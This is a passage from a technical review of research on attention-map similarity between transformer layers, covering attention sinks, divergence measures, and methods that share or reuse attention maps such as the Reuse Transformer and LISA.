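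The last layer also differs somewhat from the one before it. Between layers 31 and 32, the final token's attention weight on itself rises from 0.08 to 0.16 in the shortest text and from 0.09 to 0.22 in the longest. Mu and colleagues recommend leaving the first and last few layers out of any sharing for reasons like this.

Gemma-7B has a simpler pattern. Its first four layers differ from the others, and the remaining 24 are all highly similar to each other, with no separate group in the middle.

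Mu and colleagues argue that the pattern of similarity is an inherent property of the model and does not depend on the task. In LLaMA3-8B, the first layer differed from the others on every task, and the fifth and sixth were always similar. But the table suggests that this does not hold for the middle layers. In the five-token text, layers 9 to 17 put at least 0.74 of their attention on the first token and do not stand out from the other layers. In the 702-token text, they put between 0.17 and 0.40 on it. The layers where a model's attention can change may be fixed, while the text determines how much it changes.

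Attention to the first token also affects how to read Mu and colleagues' baseline, the much larger divergence between two unrelated sentences. In layer 26, the first token gets at least 0.78 of the attention in all of their listed examples. Two rows that both put at least 0.78 on the same position can have a TV of at most 0.22 and a JSD of at most 0.15. If the baseline sentences resembled these examples, their maps can't have differed much in such a layer. A JSD of 0.05 between neighbouring layers would then be about a third of the largest difference that unrelated texts could produce there, although it is only a fourteenth of the full range from 0 to 0.693.

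### Heads compared one by one

The low values for large language models come from averages over heads. Mu and colleagues compared single heads in LLaMA3-8B on maths problems, so their results are more directly comparable to those for BERT. The next table gives both sets of results on the same two scales. The ranges come from the bounds between TV and JSD, so they show the possible values, not a margin of error.

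| Neighbouring layers of | Heads compared | Reported value | TV | JSD in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-layer BERT | Closest match, most similar head | Similarity about 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| 24-layer BERT | Closest match, fifth from the bottom | Similarity about 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 24-layer BERT | Closest match, least similar head | Similarity below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.12 |
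| LLaMA3-8B | Average of all heads | JSD below 0.05 | Below 0.32 | Below 0.05 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Closest match, mean over heads | JSD below 0.1 in most layers | Below 0.45 | Below 0.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Same index or random, mean over heads | JSD about 0.2 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.2 |

The table treats the LLaMA values as nats. If they are in bits, 0.05 becomes 0.035 nats and 0.2 becomes 0.14, which would not change the overall pattern.

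When both studies use the closest match, the ranges overlap. A mean JSD just below 0.1 in LLaMA3-8B would be compatible with a TV of 0.2, as in BERT's best-matched head, or 0.4, as in the head with the fifth-worst match. These figures do not show that the layers of a large language model are more alike than those of BERT. The value below 0.05 looks lower mainly because it comes from averages over 32 heads. The BERT figures also include the rows for every token of a text, while the LLaMA figures include only the row for the last token.

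How heads are matched between layers matters a good deal in LLaMA3-8B. On average, a head is at least twice as far, in JSD, from a random head of the previous layer as from its closest match. Some of that gap is inevitable because the closest match is picked from 32 candidates. But if all the heads in a layer had nearly the same map, the choice of match would hardly matter, and this seems to be the case in layers 2 to 6 of Xiao and colleagues' translation model. Heads within a layer therefore appear to vary more in LLaMA3-8B than in that model, even though LLaMA3-8B's layer averages are so similar.

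### Which tokens the layers select

In models with indexers, researchers can also compare layers by the tokens their indexers select. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, each layer's indexer selects 2,048 earlier tokens for all of the layer's attention heads. Developers train each indexer to approximate its own layer's attention combined over all heads, so the selection is another summary of the whole layer and doesn't show which head attends to which token.

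*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the top-*k* overlap of these selections for every pair of layers in a model with 47 layers and 30 billion parameters, using 768 texts of 200,000 tokens. Neighbouring layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens, while early and late layers shared 40% or less.

All of these figures are far above the 1% expected by chance at the end of such a text. Fewer tokens are available at earlier positions, and all of them are selected at the first 2,048 positions, so the chance level averaged over all positions is about 6%. Even the early and late layers may therefore agree much more than random selections would. Some of that agreement could come from layers tending to select the same positions, such as those of the most recent tokens.

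Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat Sparse Attention*, report lower overlap for LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. It has 28 attention layers and uses 3 billion of its 69 billion parameters for each token. On 20 texts of 8,192 tokens, neighbouring layers shared 57.4% of their selected tokens, measured over the last 2,048 positions. Yet one layer's selection covered 93.2% of the next layer's attention.

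Both numbers can be true because attention is so unevenly distributed. If two neighbouring layers, A and B, each select their 2,048 most attended tokens, they have about 1,176 in common, and each selects 872 that the other does not. A's selection misses 6.8% of B's attention, so the 872 tokens that only B selected hold at most that much, an average of about 0.008% each. The 872 that only A selected get even less of B's attention, since none of them made B's own top 2,048. That leaves at least 86.4% of B's attention on the tokens that both layers selected, an average of 0.07% each. The shared tokens therefore get, on average, at least nine times as much of B's attention as those that only one layer selected.

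This calculation requires each selection to follow the layer's own attention weights. Zan and colleagues describe the selection that way in one place, but elsewhere they say trained indexers make it, and these only approximate the order of the weights. The uneven distribution would explain the two numbers either way.

The chance baseline is much higher here than in the longer texts. Over the positions that Zan and colleagues measured, two random selections of 2,048 tokens would overlap by about 29%, and each would cover about 29% of the attention. Both measured results are well above that, but random selection is too weak a standard. The two layers in the earlier example, which always select the latest 1,024 tokens and choose another 1,024 at random, overlapped by 57%, almost exactly what Zan and colleagues found. The overlap alone therefore isn't evidence that neighbouring layers of this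 model select the same tokens because of their content.

The coverage is better evidence. Zan and colleagues found that about 83% of the model's attention falls on the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. In their sparse design, these regions are the first 16 tokens and the most recent 1,024. If the 83% refers to regions of that size, a selection that adds 1,008 other tokens at random would cover about 86%. The neighbouring layer's selection covers 93.2%, so it captures about half of the attention that the other selection would miss. Neighbouring layers do seem to agree on some of the more distant tokens, but those tokens receive only a small part of the attention.

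The maps also become less similar as layers get farther apart. Zan and colleagues note that the lowest coverage for any pair of layers starts to drop noticeably once they are more than four layers apart.

The two studies find different amounts of overlap between neighbouring layers, although both models use the same basic method. Text length may explain part of the gap. In a text of 8,192 tokens, 2,048 is a quarter of the total, so each layer has to select many tokens that get almost no attention, and tiny differences decide which ones. In a text of 200,000 tokens, 2,048 is only about 1%. The models also differ in training and layer arrangement, and neither study varies one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

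### Blocks and transitions

Bai and colleagues plotted the overlap for all pairs of layers and found that similar layers formed blocks: layers 3 to 5, 6 to 8, 17 to 30, and 31 to 36. Overlap fell more quickly between blocks than within them. They infer that a few transition layers shift the model's attention considerably, while the layers between them keep selecting much the same tokens.

The distance between two layers is therefore not enough to predict how similar they are. Layers 17 and 30 belong to the same block despite being 13 layers apart, while layers 5 and 6 are adjacent but belong to different blocks. Even across block boundaries, adjacent layers shared at least about 70% of their tokens, so no more than about 600 of the 2,048 changed from one layer to the next.

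LLaMA3-8B also has groups of similar layers, but its transitions differ in kind. Between layers 2 and 3, about 0.9 of the attention in the five-token example moves to the first token. In a selection of 2,048 tokens, the same shift might replace only one token, so top-*k* overlap would hardly change. If a layer instead replaced hundreds of tokens that together hold 5% of its attention, the TV would change by only about 0.05. JSD between average maps is sensitive to the few tokens with the most weight, while overlap is sensitive to the many tokens with little weight. Both measures still show groups of similar layers, so the groups are less likely to be a product of how researchers measure similarity.

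Across these models, neighbouring layers are usually more alike than distant ones, in encoder-decoder attention as well as self-attention, and in images as well as text. The exceptions tend to be the earliest layers, including one in the translation model, two in LLaMA3-8B and four in Gemma-7B. In the 47-layer model, the early layers form the smallest blocks. Clark and colleagues found another peculiarity in BERT's lower layers, where some heads spread attention so widely that no word gets more than about a tenth of it.

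The studies differ on how far the similarity extends. In the translation model and Gemma-7B, all layers after the first few form one large group. On longer texts, LLaMA3-8B has a distinct middle group, and its later layers return to a pattern much like that of layers 3 to 8. In the 47-layer model, the largest block of similar layers is in the middle, and the late layers do not return to the selections of the early ones. Where attention changes in one model is therefore a poor guide to where it changes in another, even when the models are similar in size, like LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B.

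## Why neighbouring layers attend to the same tokens

A layer in a standard transformer does not receive the attention weights of the layer before it, so something else must make their maps similar. Possible causes are attention sinks, a preference for nearby tokens, a residual stream that changes little from one layer to the next, the training data and, in some models, the architecture. Most of these could make two maps similar even if neither layer linked verbs to their subjects.

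### Attention sinks

When no token is useful, a head can put nearly all its attention weight on a token with a very small value vector, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes attention sinks as a way for heads to abstain, which softmax does not otherwise allow.

StreamingLLM, a 2024 method for running models on very long streams of text, relies on such sinks. As Zan and colleagues describe it, a model that keeps only the first few tokens and a window of recent ones still predicts text with steady accuracy. The sink token doesn't need a relevant meaning. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks persist even in strings of random tokens.

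The first token suits this role because every position can attend to it. The causal mask stops it from attending to any other token, so its vector in each layer doesn't depend on the text that follows. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* shows that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2, where the length of the token's vector also rises sharply. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the vector then becomes nearly the same for different texts.

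The first token's vector also stays nearly the same from layer to layer after the sink forms. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that the cosine similarity between its vectors in any two of these layers is close to 1. Each layer can therefore learn queries that match almost the same vector, which would explain why so many layers use the same sink.

Experiments with gates are the best evidence that sinks form because heads need a way to have almost no effect. A gate lets a head do this without a sink by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes tests by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model. A separate gate for each head cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, while a single gate value for all heads left it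 at 30.1%.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Input-dependent gates removed the sinks when each head, or each number in the output, had its own gate, but not when the heads shared one gate per token. Gates with a fixed value didn't remove the sinks either. A layer's heads evidently need to turn off at different times, which a shared gate doesn't allow.

In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the gate shared by all heads shrank the unusually large values in the model's vectors, but much of the attention sink remained. The sudden growth of the first token's vector may help a sink form, but the two can be separated.

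OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead give each head an extra learned score in the softmax, which can absorb weight without contributing a value vector. DeepSeek-V4 has a similar score, but its first token can still receive substantial attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026). *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* therefore goes too far in concluding that any change that lets a head assign less total attention removes the sink. In models with this extra score, the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1, so researchers who compute JSD must either include the extra entry or rescale the others.

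### How a shared sink lowers the divergence

Suppose two rows both put a weight of *s* on the first token and divide the rest over entirely different tokens. At the first token, P, Q and their average M are equal, so the log ratio is 0. At every other token one row has a weight of 0, so M is half the other row's weight and the log ratio is ln 2. Each of the two KL terms is then (1 − s) ln 2, and so is their mean:

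JSD = (1 − s) ln 2

If *s* is 0.9, the JSD is 0.069, even though the two rows give weight to no common token except the sink. This is below 0.1, the level at which Mu and colleagues describe most heads in LLaMA3-8B as having a highly similar counterpart. Removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises the JSD to 0.693, its maximum.

The same reasoning applies to rows that partly agree. If D is the JSD between the rescaled remainders, the JSD between the full rows is (1 − s) D. The table applies this to a measured JSD of 0.05.

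| Weight of both rows on the sink | Largest possible JSD | JSD without the sink, if the full rows have 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.208 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.139 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.50 |

Matching each head with its closest counterpart doesn't solve the problem, because a head that attends mainly to the first token can be paired with another that does the same. If two matched heads each put 0.8 on the first token and have a JSD of 0.1, the JSD between their remaining weights, rescaled to sum to 1, is 0.5, almost three-quarters of the maximum. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examined plots of the maps in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and found that most heads attended mainly to the first token or along the diagonal. These patterns tended to stay the same for different inputs.

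A sink can also make layers less alike if its weight changes. In the 702-token maths text, the first token's weight in LLaMA3-8B drops from 0.57 in layer 8 to 0.30 in layer 9, which alone accounts for a JSD of at least 0.04. The middle layers of this model may therefore stand out partly because their heads put less weight on the sink, not only because they attend to different words.

### Similarity without the first token

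Mu and colleagues checked whether the first token explained their results. They excluded its weight, applied what they call "re-softmaxing" to the remaining weights, and compared the layers of LLaMA3-8B again on the questions about everyday physics. Neighbouring layers still appeared similar, with a JSD of around 0.05.

How much this result shows depends on whether "re-softmaxing" means rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 or applying softmax to them a second time. A second softmax would make almost any two layers look alike. Suppose two tokens remain, with weights of 0.08 and 0.02. Rescaling gives 0.8 and 0.2, which preserves their ratio. A second softmax gives about 0.515 and 0.485, because softmax depends on the difference between its inputs, which is only 0.06.

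The reported value makes a second softmax very unlikely. The physics questions average about 40 tokens, leaving about 39 after the first is removed. Even if one layer put all its weight on one of these tokens and the next layer put all its weight on another, a second softmax would flatten both rows so much that their JSD would be only about 0.01. The researchers therefore probably rescaled the weights or recomputed each head's softmax without the first token. These two methods are equivalent for a single head.

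If so, neighbouring layers also attend similarly to tokens other than the sink, at least when researchers average their heads. If D were 0.05 and the first token's weight were 0.6, the full rows would have a JSD of 0.02. The sink lowers the divergence considerably in this case, but the layers would be similar without it.

The remaining agreement may come from tokens that carry little content. In the 37-token physics question that Mu and colleagues list, layer 25 puts 0.76 of its attention on the first token. Of the other 0.24, at least 0.14 goes to the final full stop, the letter "A", a colon and a line break. None of the question's other words is among the five most attended tokens.

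Some of these tokens may be sinks too. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that punctuation can act as a local sink, but that it often also collects information from the words before it. A head that attends to a full stop could therefore be adding little to the output or using information from the preceding sentence, and we can't tell which from the attention weight alone.

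Larger models can have additional sinks far into the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found them in reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, including two at about the 1,120th and 2,768th tokens. These sinks form in the middle layers and last for several layers, and they could make those layers look alike even after the first token is removed. They are absent or very weak in small base models, so they probably matter less for LLaMA3-8B.

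### Nearby tokens

Recent tokens also get a large share of the attention. Mu and colleagues list the five most attended tokens in each layer of LLaMA3-8B for a text of more than a thousand tokens. In all 30 layers from layer 3 on, the first token ranks highest, and 119 of the remaining 120 places are filled by tokens from the last 16 in the text. The exception is a "the" about 300 tokens back.

In LongCat-Flash-Lite, the first few tokens and a window of recent ones together hold about 83% of the attention. Zan and colleagues found that, in texts of 8,192 tokens, this share levels off at about that value after the first 5,000 tokens. Beyond that point, the number of distant tokens keeps growing, but their combined share of the attention does not increase.

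This limits how much distant tokens can affect the comparison between layers. If two layers divided the 83% in exactly the same way but put the remaining 17% on entirely different tokens, their JSD would be 0.17 × ln 2, or about 0.12. But two layers could also divide the 83% very differently. If one put it all on the first token and the other put it all on the latest word, their rows would have almost nothing in common.

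A preference for nearby tokens may have little to do with content, but it could also reflect grammar, since an adjective is usually close to its noun and a verb is often close to its subject. Two layers that both attend to the previous word might do so because of its position or because of its grammatical role.

### The residual stream changes slowly

Mu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that neighbouring layers receive similar inputs. Jiang et al. (2025), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, found that in common transformers, the closer two layers are, the more similar their vectors are. *OrthoRank* reports the same for tokens other than the sink in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The vectors of these tokens are similar in adjacent layers, but the differences accumulate until those in the final layer have little in common with those in the early layers.

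*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between some adjacent later layers, such as layers 23 to 28 of one model, and classifies these layers as "idle".

But a cosine of 0.95 still leaves room for a substantial change. If a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream, and that vector is *r* times as long as the stream, the cosine between the old and new streams is

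1 / √(1 + r²)

For a cosine of 0.95, *r* is 0.33, so the layer has added a vector a third as long as the stream it received. After ten such layers, each adding a vector in a new direction, the cosine between the first stream and the last would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The inputs to neighbouring layers can therefore be very similar while the inputs to distant layers are quite different, and attention maps usually show the same pattern.

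Some layers change the stream more than others. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that updates in the middle layers are nearly at right angles to the stream, while updates in later layers are smaller relative to the stream and point more in its direction. In Pythia, a family of open language models, updates were less similar to the stream for questions that required more reasoning steps. Similarity measured on simple questions may therefore overstate the similarity on harder ones.

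Layers with similar inputs attend to the same tokens only if their query and key matrices respond to similar features of those inputs. Each layer has its own matrices, and in the proof by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, random heads had uncorrelated scores even with the same input.

Training seems to make layers respond more alike. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) computed a Jacobian for each layer, a matrix that describes how a small change in a token's vector changes what the layer adds to it. They used it to find the directions to which the layer responds most strongly. These directions lined up between layers in trained models but not in untrained ones. In two Pythia models, the alignment grew throughout training and became strongest between adjacent layers. However, the Jacobian includes the feed-forward network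 as well as attention, so the result doesn't show that the query and key matrices alone are aligned.

Similar maps could also arise without any such alignment. Liu and Liu (2025) argue in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* that if the vectors of all tokens in a layer become nearly parallel, a head can no longer distinguish them and spreads its attention evenly. Two layers in this state would have almost identical maps.

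They expect uniform attention mainly in the higher layers, but measurements from two models suggest otherwise. In Mu and colleagues' examples, the last 14 layers of LLaMA3-8B put about half or more of their attention on the first token, which is far from uniform. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* found uniform attention in Gemma-3-4B mostly in lower layers, such as layer 2. Uniform attention may explain some of the similarity between those lower layers, but it explains little in the upper layers of these models.

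### Training data

Sinks, like the alignment between layers, develop during training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that this concentration on the first token emerged in models without gates but was largely absent in models with them.

The similarity also depends on the training data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared BERT models trained on Wikipedia and on random data, and concluded that the similarity results from training a model for natural language.

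But the Wikipedia model's layers were also more similar to each other than the other model's when both models processed random input. Such input has no subjects or verbs, so the heads can't have been following grammatical relations. Fixed patterns, such as attending to a neighbouring position or to a sink, can occur with any input. Training on language may have produced these patterns, which then persisted on random input.

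The random data is also an extreme control, because a model has little reason to learn useful attention if no token helps to predict another. A model trained on real sentences with shuffled words would be more informative, because it could still learn which words tend to occur together but not how word order relates them. If its layers were as similar as those of a normal model, word order and grammar would not be needed to explain the similarity.

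The comparison also used only the two most similar heads for each pair of layers, so one pair of heads with the same fixed pattern would be enough to give a high similarity value.

### Architecture

Some models pass attention from layer to layer by design. He, Ravula and colleagues (2020), in *RealFormer*, modified BERT so that each head adds its scores to those of the head with the same number in the previous layer, and then applies softmax to the sum. Because exponentials turn sums into products, each new weight is proportional to the old one multiplied by an exponential:

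weight⁽ˡ⁾(i, j) ∝ weight⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(i, j) × exp(new score(i, j))

If a RealFormer layer's new scores are all 0, it repeats the previous layer's attention map exactly. In a standard transformer, scores of 0 would spread the attention evenly. RealFormer layers therefore only have to learn how their attention should differ from the previous layer's.

He et al. compared same-numbered heads in neighbouring layers of 12-layer BERT models, using 8,192 texts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the heads' attention distributions was much lower in RealFormer than in the standard model, especially in the middle layers. Part of this difference arises because same-numbered heads correspond across layers in RealFormer, whereas head numbering is arbitrary in standard BERT.

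Their colour scheme marks heads with a median JSD above 0.75. JSD can't exceed 0.693 nats, so they must have used bits, and their threshold of 0.25 for similar heads is about 0.17 nats. Many of the heads they mark as similar might not meet Mu and colleagues' threshold of 0.05.

Carrying the scores forward raised accuracy at predicting hidden words from 73.64% to 73.94% in the 24-layer BERT and from 73.72% to 74.76% in a 36-layer version. He and colleagues suggest that the design may stabilize training. Every RealFormer layer still computes new scores, so the gain doesn't show that standard layers waste their computation.

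Other designs make layers differ. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 59 model releases and finds growing use of hybrids, which combine different kinds of layers. In these hybrids, some layers use full softmax attention and others use sparse attention. Linear-attention and state-space layers compress the earlier text into a running state instead of keeping each token separately. They have no softmax row over individual tokens, so researchers can't directly compute the JSD between one of these layers and a softmax layer.

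Even two softmax layers may differ by design. A layer limited to a window of recent tokens cannot attend to the first token of a long text. If the full-attention layer next to it puts 0.6 of its attention on that token, the JSD between their rows is at least 0.27, however similar their query and key matrices are. In such a model, it makes more sense to compare each layer with the nearest layer of the same kind.

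### How much similarity is left for content

The share of attention that two rows have in common, 1 − TV, is the sum of the smaller of their two weights at each token, so the overlap can be broken down by token. In the 702-token maths text, layers 24 and 25 of LLaMA3-8B share at least 0.80 of their attention. The first token contributes 0.71, the name "Axel" from the problem 0.05, a colon 0.03, and the word "pesos" 0.01.

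"Axel" is the best candidate for content-based agreement in this example. It is among the five most attended tokens in 12 of the last 14 layers, and the answer may require the name. But it also comes directly after a colon and seems to be the first word of the final problem, so the layers could be attending to it because of its position. Moving the name later in the sentence would help to separate the effects of content and position.

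The coverage results for LongCat-Flash-Lite are more systematic evidence that neighbouring layers agree on some distant tokens, although some of those tokens may be punctuation or additional sinks. Distant tokens get only about 17% of that model's attention, but the share of attention that depends on content could be higher, because attention to recent tokens can depend on content too. The available measurements therefore don't give a single figure for how much of the similarity comes from content.

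Mu and colleagues compared layers on unrelated sentences with the first token included, and on the same sentence with the first token removed. They did not compare layers on unrelated sentences of equal length with the first token removed, which would be fairly simple to do. If the JSD were also around 0.05, position and format could explain the remaining similarity. If it were much higher, the similarity would depend on the text itself.

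Such a test should also match heads one to one and remove any other sinks. Running it on the same model trained with and without gates would show how much similarity disappears when heads no longer need a sink.

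## What happens when one layer reuses another's attention

Similar attention maps in two layers are not necessarily redundant. A layer's map is redundant if the model works equally well without computing it. To test this directly, researchers can have the layer reuse an earlier layer's attention weights and measure how much worse the model becomes.

When a layer reuses another layer's attention map, it loses only its own queries and keys. It keeps its value vectors, output matrix and feed-forward network, so it can still use the same attention weights to move different information. If the model performs as well as before, the layer did not need its own map, but removing the whole layer could still hurt performance.

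Reusing an earlier layer's attention map tests different things depending on whether the reuse begins during or after training. In a trained model, the other weights have adapted to the layer's original map, so reuse tests whether the earlier map is a close enough substitute. A model trained with reuse can organize its layers around the shared map, which tests whether a network needs so many separate maps.

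### Models trained with shared maps

Xiao and colleagues divided the decoder layers of their translation model into groups of neighbours. The lowest layer in each group computed the attention weights, and the others reused them. To choose the groups, they defined the similarity of layers *m* to *n* as an average over all pairs of different layers in that range:

sim(m, n) = mean of [ln 2 − JSD(i, j)]

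The researchers' method starts at layer 1 and finds the largest group of layers whose similarity is at least a threshold θ, then continues from the next layer up. They trained a new model with these groups, measured its attention maps, used them to regroup the layers, and repeated this until the groups stopped changing.

The method made translation about 1.3 times as fast across ten tasks, while the average BLEU score, which measures out of 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, fell from 27.37 to 27.31. Changes on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.31. The researchers shared attention across fewer layers for Chinese and Russian to preserve quality.

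This success does not show that the maps were nearly equal beforehand, because the looser self-attention threshold of 0.3 allows a mean JSD of up to 0.393, or 57% of the maximum. At that level, more than half of the attention is on different tokens.

The averaging can also hide one layer that is very different from the rest. Suppose layers 2 to 6 had identical maps and layer 1 had nothing in common with them. Of the 15 pairs of layers, 5 would have a JSD of 0.693 and the rest 0, for a mean of 0.231. All six layers would count as one group, even at the stricter threshold of 0.4.

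Xiao and colleagues also trained a model in which all six decoder layers shared one set of self-attention maps, and encoder-decoder attention was shared within two groups of three layers. It scored 27.58 BLEU on English to German, compared with 27.52 for the standard model. Layer 1's maps had differed from those of the other layers in their similarity measurements, yet after retraining, all the layers above it could use them. Encoder-decoder attention was harder to share. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, which allows more sharing, lowered the score by 0.5 to 0.8 BLEU.

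Two designs from 2021, LazyFormer and the Reuse Transformer, extended attention reuse beyond Xiao and colleagues' translation models. In the Reuse Transformer, Bhojanapalli and colleagues let a layer reuse another layer's attention maps for some or all of its heads. When they reused the maps for all heads in the 24-layer BERT, layers 2 to 13 used the maps of layer 1. This model predicted hidden words with 73.64% accuracy, compared with 73.76% for the standard model, and its scores after fine-tuning were also about the same.

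The shared layers had no query or key matrices, which made the model smaller. Adding two layers brought it back to its original size, and accuracy rose to 74.13%. At least in this model, the parameters were more useful in extra layers than in computing a separate attention map for every layer.

T5, an encoder-decoder language model, also did about as well with sharing as without it. The vision transformer had the clearest loss, with its image classification accuracy falling from 84.51% to 83.55% when half of its 12 layers reused the first layer's maps. Its layers had been more alike than those of either BERT model. The model with the most similar layers was therefore not the one least affected by sharing, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

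Mu and colleagues tried the same with a small language model of 164 million parameters, trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens. In this model, 8 of the 12 layers reused attention maps from lower layers. It averaged 43.2% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 43.4% for a standard model, and the researchers call the sharing lossless.

However, this comparison has little power to detect a loss, because the standard model scored only about six points above the 37.5% expected from random guessing. The tests also left out school maths and trivia, where sharing lowered scores the most in larger models.

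### Copying maps into a finished model

Mu and colleagues' main experiments used models that were already trained. In LLaMA3-8B, they replaced the attention maps of 17 of the 32 layers with copies from lower layers, without further training. They calculated the modified model's score on each of 12 tests as a percentage of the original's, and these percentages averaged 46.67%.

Even that figure overstates performance, because guessing earns points on some of these tests. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice or yes/no question and failed everything else would keep about 30% by the same calculation. LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, with copied maps in just over half of their layers, kept 39% and 47%.

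The next table gives scores for six of the 12 tests, in per cent. For "Copied and trained", the researchers copied the maps and then trained the model on 4.2 billion tokens. "Aligned and corrected" is their own method, LISA, trained on the same amount of text with the same number of trainable parameters.

| Test | Original | Copied | Copied and trained | Aligned and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
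| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 81.1 | 75.7 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics, two options) | 80.7 | 68.6 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions, four options) | 65.0 | 24.0 | 49.1 | 61.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 67.4 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 51.7 | 1.7 | 25.9 | 45.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63.4 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 57.7 |
| Average kept, all 12 tests | 100 | 46.67 | 67.83 | 96.77 |

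The collapse is compatible with the low divergence between neighbouring layers because most of the copied maps came from more distant layers. The 17 layers that did not compute queries or keys were 5, 6 and 17 to 31, so layers 17 to 31 all used the map of layer 16. On the 702-token maths text, layer 16 puts at most 0.40 of its average attention on the first token, while layer 26 puts 0.79 on it, so even their average maps have a TV of at least 0.39.

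Copying also paired heads by number, and heads paired this way have a mean JSD of about 0.2 even between neighbouring layers. The experiment therefore rules out copying maps unchanged through many successive layers, but it doesn't test how well a layer would work with closely matched heads from the layer just below.

### Which layers and tasks are sensitive

To find where replacing attention maps hurts performance, Mu and colleagues replaced the maps of only two neighbouring layers at a time, such as layers 3 and 4 or layers 5 and 6. They used either the map from the layer below or uniform weights, which give every token the same share. Copying the map from the layer below could make performance collapse in the early layers, while even uniform weights did little harm in the deep layers.

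The uniform weights are a useful control because they differ greatly from the maps they replace. In a 40-token text, they give the first token 0.025 of the attention, while the last 14 layers of LLaMA3-8B give it about half or more, so the TV between the two is nearly 0.5 or more. If replacing a layer's map with uniform weights does little harm, then the fact that a copied map also does little harm is not evidence that the copy was accurate, because what that layer attends to may matter less.

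Another measurement supports this reading. *Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors entering and leaving each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same number of layers. It rated a layer's attention as more important the more that attention changed the vector's direction. By this measure, importance was highest in the first layer and dropped sharply in the deeper ones.

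The range of sensitive layers also depended on the task. To keep 90% of the original score on PIQA, only the early layers of LLaMA3-8B needed their own attention maps. For MMLU, the first half of the layers needed them, and for GSM8K, most layers did. Mu and colleagues also ranked the layers by how well they tolerated sharing on 100 maths problems, and layers 21 to 30 ranked highest.

Mu and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty, since GSM8K requires reasoning in several steps. But TriviaQA mostly tests recall, and copying maps into 17 layers lowered its score by 99%, slightly more than the 97% drop on GSM8K. Scores fell most on the four tests in which the model writes its own answer: GSM8K, TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions. On these tests, a wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one, and guessing rarely produces a correct answer. Difficulty and the form of the answer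 probably both matter, and the tests do not separate their effects.

Whatever the cause, similarity would not have predicted these differences, because Mu and colleagues had found much the same pattern of similarity on every task.

Early layers are sensitive to reused attention maps only when the maps are swapped in after training. In the Reuse Transformer, layers 2 to 13 of BERT used layer 1's maps from the start of training, and the model performed almost as well. A layer can depend heavily on its own map because the rest of the network has adapted to it, even if another network could do the same work with a shared map.

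### Matching the heads and correcting the scores

LISA kept 96.77% of LLaMA3-8B's performance with the same 17 layers. It works on the attention scores before softmax. A small network converts the 32 scores that the heads of the layer below give to a pair of tokens into 32 new scores, and can reorder the heads or combine several of them. A separate correction adds what the layer below lacks.

The layer still needs its own queries and keys to compute this correction, but they have only 20 numbers per head instead of 128. The correction is called low-rank because such short vectors can express only a limited range of score patterns. Mu and colleagues trained the network and the correction both to predict text and to reproduce the scores that the layer had computed in the original model.

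LISA approximates a layer's map from a neighbour's scores and a calculation that takes less compute. The 96.77% is good evidence that a full set of queries and keys contains more than the layer needs. It doesn't show that the layers' own attention was redundant, because copying without the repairs did so badly that the model must have needed at least some of the difference between the maps.

In a smaller experiment, Mu and colleagues tested the two repairs, alignment and correction, separately, with attention shared in 21 layers. On MMLU, plain copying scored 0, alignment alone scored 46.5, and both repairs together scored 56.8. On GSM8K, alignment alone scored 8.0 and both together scored 26.8. The correction alone did not help on either test. It is too small to turn one head's attention scores into those of an unrelated head, but it can adjust scores that are already close.

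Increasing the correction's queries from 4 to 32 numbers per head raised the score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, from 21.8 to 30.1, but raised the MMLU score only from 54.6 to 57.2. The details missing from a neighbour's map seem to matter most for maths.

Applying LISA to more layers also reduced performance further. With LISA in 27 of the 32 layers, the model kept 88.38% of its performance on average, but its GSM8K score fell by 39%, to 31.8.

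### Reusing only the selected tokens

In sparse-attention models, a layer can reuse an earlier layer's choice of tokens while computing its own attention weights over them. Deshmukh and colleagues found that sharing the full attention weights reduced accuracy, so their method shares only the choice of tokens.

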